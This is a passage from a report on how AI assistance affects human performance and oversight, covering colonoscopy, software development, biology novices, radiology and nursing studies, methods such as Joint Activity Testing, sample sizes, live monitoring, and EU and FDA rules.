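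Neither 3-point difference is statistically reliable. A rough calculation gives 95% intervals of −7.5 to +1.4 points against the earlier baseline and −1.5 to +7.5 points against the later one. The study doesn't show whether AI made aided colonoscopy better or worse, but it does show that the choice of baseline can change the sign of an estimate.

The right baseline depends on the decision. A clinic considering buying an AI system needs to know how its endoscopists would perform if they never used it, while a clinic that already has the system and may soon switch it off needs to know how they perform without it now. A trial in which endoscopists alternate between working with and without AI is more useful for the second decision than for the first.

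### Colonoscopy in trials and in ordinary clinics

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the same problem may have inflated the results of earlier randomised trials. If using AI made endoscopists less careful in the unaided examinations, the AI would look better by comparison. Zhou cites a review of 44 trials with more than 36,000 patients. Endoscopists in those trials found adenomas in 44.7% of patients when they used AI and 36.7% when they didn't. If unaided detection had fallen by 6 points in all of those trials, as it did in Poland, only 2 points of the 8-point difference would be a real gain.

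That is a worst case. Zhou points out that the argument depends on whether the endoscopists who did the unaided examinations in each trial had been using AI, which we can only learn by checking each trial's design. The fall in Poland may also have had other causes.

AI has often improved colonoscopy less in ordinary clinics than in trials. In a three-month test at Stanford, endoscopists found adenomas in 40.1% of patients with AI and 41.8% without it, and the unit did not keep the software. Pedersen and colleagues planned their Norwegian study using the trial results available in 2021. They expected AI to raise the share of examinations with a polyp of at least 5 mm from 30% to 35% among both experienced and less experienced endoscopists, but only the less experienced ones improved.

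The Stanford result contradicts the trials less than it seems to. Zhou reports an odds ratio of 1.14 (95% confidence interval 0.83 to 1.56), which is in the opposite direction from the raw rates, perhaps because of a statistical adjustment. If this ratio favours the AI, its interval includes the trials' average odds ratio of about 1.4.

The endoscopists' behaviour could still explain part of the gap. An endoscopist in a trial knows that someone is counting what she finds with the AI, and may inspect the bowel more carefully in those examinations. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial by Repici and colleagues in which the detection rate was 40.4% without AI and 54.8% with it, and most of the difference came from adenomas smaller than 10 mm. The software could have caused this, but so could a more careful search, since small adenomas are the easiest to overlook. The patients and doctors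 in the trials may also have differed from those in ordinary clinics.

### Developers who would not work without AI

A control group's reaction can also lead to missing data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had this problem when it tried to repeat an experiment on software developers.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the first experiment, in which 16 developers worked on projects they had contributed to for five years on average. The developers listed tasks that needed doing, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

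The developers had forecast that AI would reduce their working time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed in a 20% reduction. Their belief is a poor guide to the size of the tool's effect, or even its direction. It also makes it less likely that the working times, which the developers recorded themselves, were biased against the AI. If their optimism had influenced the records, it would have made the AI look faster.

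Some developers said they used AI more than usual because they were in the experiment, which would be a presence effect created by the study. But these developers slowed down about as much as the others. Becker and colleagues attribute the slowdown partly to the setting, since the developers already knew these large, complicated projects very well. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 Google engineers the same task and estimated that AI made them about 21% faster. They warn that a laboratory result like this may not apply to other tools or other work.

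METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) calls the data an unreliable signal. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who took part, between 30% and 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the study for the same reason. One developer reported not submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

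The coin flip can't correct for this, because it applies only to tasks that developers submit. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks of equal length. AI would save 10% of the time on 60 of them and 60% of the time on the other 40, for an average saving of 30%. If she withholds half of those 40, the study will find an average saving of 22.5%. If she withholds all 40, it will find 10%.

After the coin flip, some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If developers gave up on the tasks that would have taken longest, the remaining ones would make unaided work look faster than it is, and the AI would look less useful. Some developers also worked on something else while an AI agent ran, which made it hard to tell how long a task had taken.

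| | Change in time when developers could use AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second experiment, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second experiment, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than it had a year before, and that its new estimates are too low. The change from a 19% slowdown to an 18% speedup is therefore not a good measure of how much the tools improved. Only ten of the original 16 developers came back, and METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may also have discouraged people from taking part.

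The study could also be biased in the other direction, because developers who have lost the habit of working unaided may be slower without AI than they were before they had it. One participant compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Such a slowdown would appear in the study as a gain from AI, just as the later Polish baseline made the colonoscopy software look helpful. METR's data can't show whether this happened.

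### Novices in a biology laboratory

This kind of bias matters more in a safety evaluation. A company that overestimates how much AI helps its programmers wastes money, but researchers who underestimate how much AI helps an untrained person do dangerous laboratory work may declare an unsafe system safe.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble the process of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. Both groups had the internet, and one also had the leading language models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

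Four of the 77 people with language models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The ratio of success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial couldn't establish whether the models helped or hindered people. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with the models and 19% without. At the control group's observed rate, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

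Other results suggest that the models helped somewhat. In the cell-culture task, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group (p = 0.059). People with models also did better at 21 of the 22 tracked steps, though these steps aren't independent, since nobody can reach the last step of a task without completing the earlier ones. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that models raise the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

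Hong and colleagues hid the group assignments from the people who assessed the samples, but could not hide them from the participants. All participants had taken a four-hour course on using language models before the random assignment, so the control group knew what kind of help they were doing without. The trial would underestimate the risk if they tried harder to compensate, and overestimate it if they became discouraged.

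There is little sign of either. The two groups gave similar ratings of their effort and frustration throughout. Twelve people in the control group and 13 in the other left early or attended too few sessions, so the control group was no more likely to drop out. But effort ratings are weak evidence, because people in the circuit-board experiment who missed more defects after a robot's inspection also said they had worked hard.

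Between the second and eighth weeks, people without models became more convinced that models would have helped them, while people with models came to find them less helpful. Surveying only the control group would have given a misleading picture of what the models could do. But chance is a bigger problem for the main result than people's reactions to their group, because two or three more successes in either group would have completely changed the comparison.

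### A high score for the model alone

Before the trial, the models had done better than experts on several biology benchmarks. A benchmark scores a model's answers to a fixed set of questions, so it leaves out what a person has to do with those answers. Participants in Hong's trial had to ask the right questions, notice when the models gave wrong DNA sequences, and carry out the procedure by hand. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

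The trial of diagnostic reasoning by Goh and colleagues shows the same gap in a task with no laboratory work. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, 18 points higher than physicians without access to it. Physicians with access scored only about two points higher than those without. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.60).

A hospital that looked only at the model's score would expect far more from the tool than its doctors would get. The 92% measures how well GPT-4 could do on these cases, while *T* depends on how the physicians used it. The trial also doesn't show that the hospital should use the model alone, because these were written cases with the relevant facts already collected. In a clinic, someone has to examine the patient and decide what to tell the model.

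Model-only scores can also underestimate how much an AI would help, because an AI that does worse than a person overall may still catch some of the cases that the person misses. They can hide harm too. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes an experiment with nurses and nursing students in which the AI struggled with some patients whom the participants judged easily by themselves. This suggested that the two would complement each other, but when the participants saw the AI's misleading predictions, they misjudged those patients as well.

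In *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems*, Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024) extend the criticism to safety tests that score a model's replies one at a time. They argue that some harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, develop over many conversations in which each reply looks acceptable. Finding these harms requires measuring the people as well as the model.

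### Reading in a study and in a hospital

A test that includes people can still be unrealistic. Radiologists in a reader study know that no patient depends on their answers, and they usually see far more disease than they would at work. The *laboratory effect* is the difference between how they read in a study and how they read in the clinic.

This effect may change aided and unaided reading by different amounts, which would make the comparison between them unfair. In the mammogram experiment described earlier, radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in a research session. An AI could therefore have raised detection by up to 30 percentage points in the clinic, but by at most 12 in the session. A reader study with many cancers might underestimate how much an AI can improve detection.

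Studies of reading speed suggest that a laboratory can also exaggerate the benefit of AI. Shin, Han and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists*, describe an experiment by Sung and colleagues in which six radiologists took an average of 24 seconds to read a chest X-ray without AI and 12 seconds with it. Shin's team measured 11 radiologists during their ordinary work. The hospital's system displayed the AI's results for two months and hid them for another two. Across 18,680 X-rays, the average time was 14.8 seconds without AI and 13.3 seconds with it.

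The hospital's radiologists were already reading quickly without AI, so AI could save them less time. Shin and colleagues cite another study of routine work, at a health screening centre, where the median reading time rose from 14 to 19 seconds with AI.

Even the saving of 1.5 seconds may be partly due to differences in the X-rays. The AI found something abnormal in 44.5% of the X-rays in the months without its help, but in only 37.4% in the months with it. Shin and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have picked easier X-rays once they could see the AI's scores on their worklist. This would be a presence effect on which work people choose, much like the one on the developers' choice of tasks.

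Their figures allow a rough correction:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI found nothing abnormal | 13.1 s | 10.8 s |
| AI found something abnormal | 18.4 s | 18.6 s |

These times give a saving of 1.7 seconds if each period keeps its own mix of X-rays, and 1.2 seconds if both periods have the mix from the months without help. The easier mix therefore accounts for about a third of the 1.7-second saving. The correction is incomplete because radiologists might also have picked the easiest X-rays within each row.

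All of the time saved came from X-rays on which the AI found nothing. Most of these patients are healthy, so spending less time on their X-rays may be sensible. But this group also includes every abnormal X-ray that the AI failed to flag. The study didn't measure accuracy, so it can't show whether the radiologists missed more of these abnormalities.

### What routine screening can and cannot settle

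One reply to all these problems is that a health service doesn't need to separate *T*, *E* and *C*. It can introduce the AI into routine work for a randomly chosen half of its patients and compare their outcomes with those of the other half. If readers relax, search less or follow bad advice, the results will include the consequences.

The best example is Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), the Swedish trial of about 106,000 women whose sensitivity and specificity appear at the start of this report. The women came for ordinary screening, so cancer was as rare as it usually is and the radiologists' decisions had real consequences. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the other main results:

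| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Radiologists also did 44% fewer readings with AI, because most examinations had one reader instead of two. An *interval cancer* is one found after a woman has been cleared and before her next screening. Interval cancers are a good test of whether readers have become careless, because a cancer they overlook may appear later regardless of what they believed about the AI.

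The ratio of interval cancers between the groups was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This met the trial's standard for showing that AI was not unacceptably worse, but it doesn't establish that AI reduced interval cancers. Any effect of the AI on the radiologists' attention did not cancel the gain in detection. The trial provides stronger evidence about ordinary screening than any small reader study can.

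*C* could still have affected the size of the gain. The radiologists knew which examinations came without AI. If those who did the standard readings also worked with AI on other days, they may have read less carefully without it, as the Polish endoscopists may have done. The detection rate of 5.0 without AI would then be too low. Comparing it with the same radiologists' detection rates from before the trial would help to check this.

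The extra detections are also hard to interpret. With AI, radiologists found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared between that screening and the next. Some of the rest would probably have turned up at the next screening or later, and finding those early may have helped the women. Others might never have caused harm, but finding them would still raise measured sensitivity because each one counts as a success. The trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

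Nor do these totals show how radiologists did on the cancers that the AI missed. The formula from the section on missed cases makes the difficulty clear. Sensitivity was 6.7 points higher with AI. Suppose that the AI marked 90% of the cancers. If it did no harm on the other 10%, it must have raised detection by 7.4 points on those it marked. If it reduced detection on the other 10% by 32 points, as in the NHS reader study, it must have raised detection by 11 points on those it marked. Both cases give the same overall result. (The formula ignores the change from two readers to one, which makes this only a rough guide.)

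With about eight cancers per 1,000 women, the second case would mean that roughly one woman in 4,000 had a cancer that a radiologist would have found without the AI but missed with it. The average result would still improve, because other women would have gained more than these women lost. To check whether this happened, researchers would need to compare how often radiologists found the cancers that the AI scored as low risk in each group. There would be few such cancers even in a trial of this size. Screening found about 340 cancers in the AI group and 265 in the other, and each group had 80 to 95 interval cancers.

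## Tests that reveal the changes before and after deployment

Tests much smaller than the Swedish trial can show how people perform when the AI is wrong, if researchers choose cases on which it fails and report those results separately. A laboratory at Ohio State University has been developing a method for this, *Joint Activity Testing* (JAT), since 2020. Morey and Rayo's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* describes it as a way to evaluate how well people and a machine perform together as the challenge increases.

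### How Joint Activity Testing works

A test has four steps:

1. Choose cases that cover a range of difficulty, including some on which the AI does well, some on which it is mediocre and some on which it is wrong.
2. Have people from the intended group of users judge the cases with the AI and without it.
3. Score each judgement, and if speed matters, time it too.
4. Plot performance against difficulty, with one line for people alone and another for people with the AI.

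Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* plots performance against case difficulty in Joint Performance Graphs. A combination of people and AI is *brittle* if it performs well on easy cases but its line on the graph drops steeply as the cases get harder.

The plot is most useful for choosing between designs. In this invented example, people without AI are right 80% of the time on every kind of case, and two versions of an AI display present the same answers differently.

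| AI's answer | Share of ordinary cases | Correct with design A | Correct with design B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 80% | 95% | 91% |
| Mediocre | 15% | 80% | 84% |
| Wrong | 5% | 40% | 72% |
| Average in ordinary work | | 90% | 89% |

A has a slightly higher average, but it drops far more when the AI makes more mistakes. If the AI were wrong in 10% of cases instead of 5%, with correspondingly fewer good answers, A's average would fall to 87% and B's only to 88%. A hospital that expects its patients or its software to change has good reason to buy B.

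Morey and Rayo also want the graphs to help people anticipate situations that nobody tested. This is the most ambitious and least reliable part of the method. A line that already slopes down is a fair warning, but a flat line doesn't rule out a sudden drop just beyond the hardest case tested.

Difficulty is also hard to define, because a case that is hard for an AI may be easy for a person. Testers have to decide which kind of difficulty to plot on the axis, and their choice could change the shape of the line.

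*Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024), a review of approaches to human-machine teamwork, calls the Ohio State work promising but "not yet definitive". The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by an American expert committee, had already found little research or guidance on testing such teams at the limits of what the AI can do.

### Nurses, a prediction and a red bar

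Morey, Rayo and Woods published the laboratory's largest test in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025. In it, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten past cases from intensive care and rated how concerned they were about each patient, on a scale up to 10. They always saw the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. Depending on the condition, they also saw an AI's estimate of the percentage chance that the patient would soon need emergency care, AI annotations that highlighted relevant data, both, or neither.

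In AI Frontiers, researchers report that participants in their study did 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading.

Performance can fall by more than 100% here because the percentages compare the AI's effect on people's concern with the gap in concern between emergency and non-emergency patients when people work alone. They don't measure the share of correct answers. Suppose unaided participants rate their concern at an average of 7 for emergency patients and 4 for non-emergency patients. The gap is 3 points, so "100% worse" means the AI moved their concern 3 points in the wrong direction. They would then give an emergency patient a 4, their unaided average for non-emergency patients. At 120%, the shift is 3.6 points and the emergency patient gets a 3.4. If misleading predictions also raise concern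 about non-emergency patients by the same amount, participants will worry more about them than about emergency patients.

In the same example, the most correct predictions move concern by 1.6 to 2 points in the right direction. Part of the difference between help and harm may come from the scale. People who already give an emergency patient a 7 can go up by only 3 points but down by much more.

The midpoints of the two ranges are a 60% gain and a 108% loss. If every prediction produced one or the other, then by the break-even formula from the section on missed cases, the AI would have to produce the gain in about 64% of cases to help on average. A system could comfortably exceed that share and still reverse people's judgement in all the remaining cases.

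Adding the annotations to the prediction made no significant difference, even though they pointed to the data behind it and might have been expected to protect people. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that the prediction appeared as a solid red bar, and Rayo thinks the bar overwhelmed whatever effect the annotations had. The prediction also answered the same question that participants had to answer, whereas they had to interpret the annotations themselves. The annotations were not an independent check, because they were also AI output and had a similar but weaker effect when shown alone.

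The experiment can't show how much of this was due to the red bar itself. To find out, researchers would have to show the same percentage in a less prominent form.

The researchers also argue that participants did not simply make less effort or leave the decision to the AI, because follow-on analyses suggested that they could not reliably recognise a wrong prediction. This is a weak reason to rule out reduced effort, since people who look less carefully at a patient's data will also be worse at recognising one.

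The experiment had 462 participants, a large number for a laboratory whose tests mostly have 20 to 30. But most were undergraduates who took part through a course. The analysis allowed for differences in clinical experience, but only 12 participants were licensed nurses, too few to show how working nurses would do. In Dratsch's mammography experiment, experience reduced the harm from wrong suggestions but didn't eliminate it, and something similar may be true here. The experiment also used only ten cases, which a large number of participants can't make up for. Spread over four displays, they leave each person two or three cases per display, and one unusual patient among the misleading cases could strongly affect the result.

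### Tests that separate one cause from another

A Joint Performance Graph can show that people do badly when the AI is wrong, but not why. They may have stopped searching, assumed that nothing was there because the AI flagged nothing, or accepted an answer they doubted. Other tests vary these possible causes one at a time.

| Test | Comparison | What it can reveal | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|---|
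| Seeded errors | The same cases with a wrong AI answer and with no AI | How often wrong output misleads people | Errors that are too obvious or too frequent |
| AI present but silent | The same unmarked cases, with and without the belief that an AI has checked them | Reassurance and relaxed effort | People who don't believe the AI is on |
| Sham AI | The same output with a different story about it | The effect of belief alone | People who see through the story |
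| Unaided judgement first | Each person's answer before and after the AI's | Who changes a right answer to a wrong one, and the reverse | A less careful first look when help is coming |
| Eye tracking | Gaze on the same cases with and without AI | Whether people looked at what they missed | People can look at something without noticing it |
| Planned withdrawal | Unaided work before and after a period with AI | Changed habits or lost skill | Other changes in the meantime |

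A test with *seeded errors* needs a group that judges the same cases without AI, which Dratsch's experiment lacked. The errors should also resemble the system's real ones, because blatant invented mistakes will make people look more watchful than they are. Taib and colleagues avoided this problem by using cancers that a commercial system had missed. Somebody who catches one error will probably check more carefully afterwards, so testers should report the first error after a long run of correct answers separately from later ones. Each person provides only one such observation, so the test needs many people.

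A test with a *silent AI* works best with three groups who all see the same unmarked images. The first group is told that there is no AI, the second that an AI has checked the images but its results will appear only at the end, and the third that the AI has checked the images and found nothing. Comparing the first two groups shows the effect of knowing that an AI is involved, while comparing the last two shows the effect of treating the absence of marks as evidence that there is nothing to find. Alberdi's comparison of readers with and without printouts combined both effects.

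(Hospitals also run new software "silently" in another sense, by letting it process real cases while the staff can't see its output. This is a good way to find the software's blind spots on local patients, but it reveals nothing about how people will behave with it.)

With a *sham AI*, the experimenter decides exactly what people see. Bernstein kept the sham AI's answers the same but varied whether radiologists thought the results would stay on file. Researchers have to ask participants afterwards whether they suspected anything, and then tell them the truth.

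Evaluators can see changes that a final score hides if they record each person's *unaided judgement first*, before showing the AI's answer. For example, a doctor might be right on 150 of 200 cases alone. After seeing the AI's answers, she corrects 20 of her mistakes but changes 8 correct answers to wrong ones, so she ends with 162. A colleague who also starts with 150, corrects 12 mistakes and spoils no correct answers ends with 162 too. The two need different help, because only the first accepted bad advice.

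This method can underestimate the harm, because people who expect help may take a less careful first look, as in Du-Crow's work. If the doctor does this, researchers will mistake her careless judgement for her normal standard. They can check for this by comparing first judgements with those of people who expect no AI.

Eye tracking is the most direct way to tell whether an AI's mark made someone stop searching early. It is less useful when people look at a target and dismiss it, which is how mammography readers miss most lesions.

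*Planned withdrawal* of the AI tests whether changes in behaviour last, as in the three-phase colonoscopy trial in Norway. A better design would measure unaided work in the first days without the AI and again some weeks later, because old habits should return faster than lost skills. A parallel group that never uses the AI would help to separate both effects from those of changes in patients or equipment.

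### How many cases a test needs

The cases that matter most are the rarest, so an ordinary sample contains very few of them. Suppose that researchers want to detect a fall from 71% to 39% on the cancers that the AI misses, like the one among the NHS readers. A standard formula gives the number of readings needed in each group:

*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²*

Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the two detection rates. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For detection rates of 0.71 and 0.39, *n* is about 34.

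If 5 people in 1,000 have cancer and the AI misses 10% of the cancers, only one examination in 2,000 shows a cancer that the AI missed. For a fall of 32 percentage points, researchers need 34 readings of such examinations in each group, and to collect them they need about 68,000 unselected examinations per group. A fall of 20 points requires about 90 readings, or 180,000 examinations, and a fall of 10 points requires about 350 readings, or 700,000 examinations.

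The Swedish screening trial had roughly 53,000 women and between 350 and 430 cancers in each group. If its AI missed a tenth of them, each group had about 40 such cancers. That would be just enough to detect a fall as large as the one in the NHS study, but not a fall of 20 points. Researchers would also need to run the AI on the control group's images to identify the cancers it would have missed.

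Researchers therefore usually fill a test set with cancers and AI errors. Every step away from ordinary work makes the study smaller:

| Share of examinations with cancer | Share of cancers the AI misses | Examinations needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 10% | 68,000 |
| 10% | 10% | 3,400 |
| 50% | 50% | 136 |

But the smallest study tests people in conditions they will never meet at work. People search more carefully when targets are common (the prevalence effect), and frequent AI errors may make them distrust the system. *Four Aspirations for Evaluating AI-Infused Technologies* (Morey, Jalaeian and colleagues) argues that evaluations should be naturalistic, but here a more naturalistic study costs more. The study in the middle row is a reasonable compromise because the AI is as reliable as it would be in practice, and ten readers could share the 3,400 examinations. Researchers could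 also mix the extra cancers gradually into ordinary work, as in the mammogram study that spread 50 of them over nine months.

The 34 readings also have to be independent, and ten readings of the same cancer are not. If one reader overlooks a faint tumour, the others probably will too. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the sample by

*1 + (m − 1)ρ*

where *m* is the number of readings per cancer and *ρ* measures how similar they are. With ten readers and an invented *ρ* of 0.3, the factor is 3.7, so each group needs about 126 readings, from 13 different cancers. Fewer will do if the same readers judge the same cancers with and without the AI, because much of the similarity then cancels out. Even so, 13 cancers may not represent everything the AI misses.

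### Checks during live use

A test before deployment can't cover everything that affects people at work. The National Academies describe an AI for detecting diabetic eye disease that was as accurate as specialists under controlled conditions but unusable in clinics in Thailand. Researchers discovered the obstacles only by going to the clinics. People's reliance on a system may also grow over months of use, and its errors may change when the patients or the software change.

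Airports have long checked security screeners' attention during real work. Software occasionally projects a fictional threat, such as a picture of a gun, onto the X-ray image of a real bag. If the screener reports it, a message says it was a test. If she doesn't, the system records a miss and tells her. This lets managers measure how often screeners find threats, even though real ones almost never appear.

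A hospital could do something similar by adding old examinations with known cancers to a radiologist's worklist, along with the AI's real output, even where it missed the cancer. If one examination in 200 is a test, a radiologist who reads 5,000 a year will see 25 tests. If she finds the cancer in 70% of them, the 95% confidence interval is about 18 percentage points either way, which is far too wide to judge her by. Twenty radiologists would see 500 tests, which narrows the interval to about 4 points either way. The method is therefore better for checking a department than for ranking its members.

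The tests also change what they measure. They make targets more common and give people regular feedback, and both may keep people alert. This is useful, but it means the results describe a department that runs such tests. A department that uses the same software without them may do worse.

Many organisations already record something much cheaper, the *override rate*, which is the share of AI answers that people reject. A very low rate can mean that nobody is checking, or that the AI is nearly always right. Even a moderate rate is hard to interpret unless somebody finds out which answers were wrong. In this invented example, each team receives 1,000 AI answers, of which 50 are wrong:

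| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Wrong answers overridden | 40 | 5 |
| Right answers overridden | 10 | 45 |
| Errors left in the finished work | 20 | 90 |

Accepting every AI answer would leave 50 errors, so Team A does better than the AI alone and Team B does worse. A manager who sees only the override rate can't tell which team is which. Her monitoring may also change the rate, since freelancers in Almog's study followed good advice less often when an evaluator could see how much they relied on the AI. The rate also leaves out cases in which the AI gave no alert, because there is nothing to override.

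*NAIL-G*, a proposed framework for the use of AI in nursing, suggests other indicators, such as the share of AI recommendations that staff independently verify and document, and the number of near misses they report. Near-miss reports can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. Documented verification is less convincing, because a nurse in a hurry can tick a box without thinking, just as Bainbridge's operators could fill in a log without thinking.

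*Unaided audits* can find errors that both the person and the AI missed. A second person judges a random sample of finished cases without seeing the AI's output or the first decision. This works well when errors are fairly common. If 5% of AI-written letters go out with a mistake, an audit of 200 should find about ten, if the auditor is careful. Random audits are impractical in cancer screening. By the earlier figures for North American screening, about one unmarked examination in 2,600 contains a cancer, so an audit of 1,000 would probably find none.

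Screening services can instead look back at interval cancers. They already know which women had them, and can check stored records to see what the AI marked at the time. Reviewers should see the old images mixed with those of healthy women, because a cancer is easier to see when you know it is there.

A hospital can also withhold the AI's output in a small, randomly chosen share of cases. It can then continually compare the same people's work with and without that output on similar patients, but this does not show how they worked before they had the AI.

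### What regulators ask for

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of their tendency to rely too much on the system, which the article calls automation bias. Awareness is a modest goal, given that a 20-hour course did not fully protect the doctors in Qazi's trial from this bias. As AI Frontiers points out, the article does not examine how AI shapes people's decisions. A company could satisfy much of it with a stop button, a manual and a training session, without measuring whether anyone catches the system's errors.

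These duties don't apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. It postpones the rules for the uses listed in the Act's third annex, which include hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The rules for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate start to apply in 2028.

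The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has two current guidance documents on human factors. *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (August 2026 edition) recommends how manufacturers should design and test devices to reduce errors in use. The other, finalised on 29 May 2026 and in effect since 1 August, explains which evidence from this work manufacturers should send to the agency. Both make recommendations, but separate regulations require many manufacturers to validate their designs.

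FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of a public briefing, explains how the guidance sorts submissions. If a manufacturer modifies a device without changing its interface, users, uses, setting, training or labelling, it needs to send only a conclusion and a short summary. If any of these change but create no important new risks in how people use the device, the manufacturer should explain why no test results are needed. Devices with critical tasks, where a mistake could cause serious harm, call for a full report with user test results. Even then, the manufacturer may argue that its interface is simple, has a long record of use or already has adequate safeguards. Lenz (2026), in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information in Medical*, notes that FDA reviewers may still ask to see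 the results.

One of the FDA's examples shows a weakness in this approach. A company changes how well its software detects bowel lesions but leaves the screen unchanged, and the FDA puts this in the lowest category, which requires only a short summary. Yet in Moher's letter experiment, the red circles looked the same to everyone, and people searched less when the circles were more reliable. A better algorithm on an unchanged screen could lead endoscopists to search less too. It could also miss different lesions from the ones they have learned to watch for. The category covers only human-factors documents, so the FDA may still want clinical evidence about the new algorithm. But that evidence will reveal a change in behaviour only if it includes people using the software.

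Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* describes plans in which a manufacturer sets out future changes to its AI. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. A sensible plan would include a test of users whenever an update changes which cases the AI misses.

### What testing costs and what patches can't fix

Joint Activity Testing is expensive and slow compared with running an algorithm on stored data, as its developers admit in AI Frontiers. Choosing the cases and analysing the results takes expertise, and the tests take up the time of the professionals who will use the system. The developers are working on software and a guide to make the method easier to use. They also have an interest in its success, since Ohio State University advertises it for commercial use. The experiments in this report give good support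 to their claim that testing people with the AI is the only reliable way to predict its effects, but that doesn't mean their version of such testing is the best one.

A checklist can catch some problems before a full test. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) offers fourteen design principles, including making the technology no more assertive than it needs to be. The red bar in the nurse study would be an obvious candidate for review under that principle. The researchers drew on 120 articles and revised the list twice after practitioners tried it on real designs. In the second round, 13 practitioners each scored two technologies from 1 to 5 on every principle. This process can make the list clearer and easier to use, but it doesn't establish that designs with high scores lead to better decisions. Rayo himself considers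 a good score insufficient unless the design is also tested with people.

Seeding errors also raises an ethical problem. A wrong answer about an old case in a laboratory harms nobody, but in a clinic, a false "normal" on a scan could delay a patient's treatment, and a false alarm could lead to a biopsy she doesn't need. Correcting the record afterwards may not be enough if the doctor has already told the patient or acted on the result. Hospitals should therefore add test cases with known answers and leave the AI's output about real patients alone. One test for every 200 examinations would still add half a percent to the workload.

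Staff should know that some cases contain planted errors, but not which ones. If managers use the results to punish individuals, staff will focus on spotting the tests. Telling staff immediately that an error was planted should limit the loss of trust that Bainbridge feared, because they will know the AI did not make it.

A withdrawal test, which switches the AI off for a random share of patients, deprives those patients of any benefit the AI provides. The test is easiest to justify while that benefit is uncertain, or where a second reader checks the cases.

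Morey, Rayo and Woods warn against relying on software fixes for the failures a test reveals. No test finds every weakness, and a patch can introduce new ones, so they would rather have evaluations that help people recognise and recover from failures nobody expected. Known faults should still be fixed, and they don't suggest otherwise. But a company that patches its software and repeats the test on the same cases learns only whether it has fixed those cases. It needs new cases to find out whether the AI now fails somewhere else, and whether its users notice.
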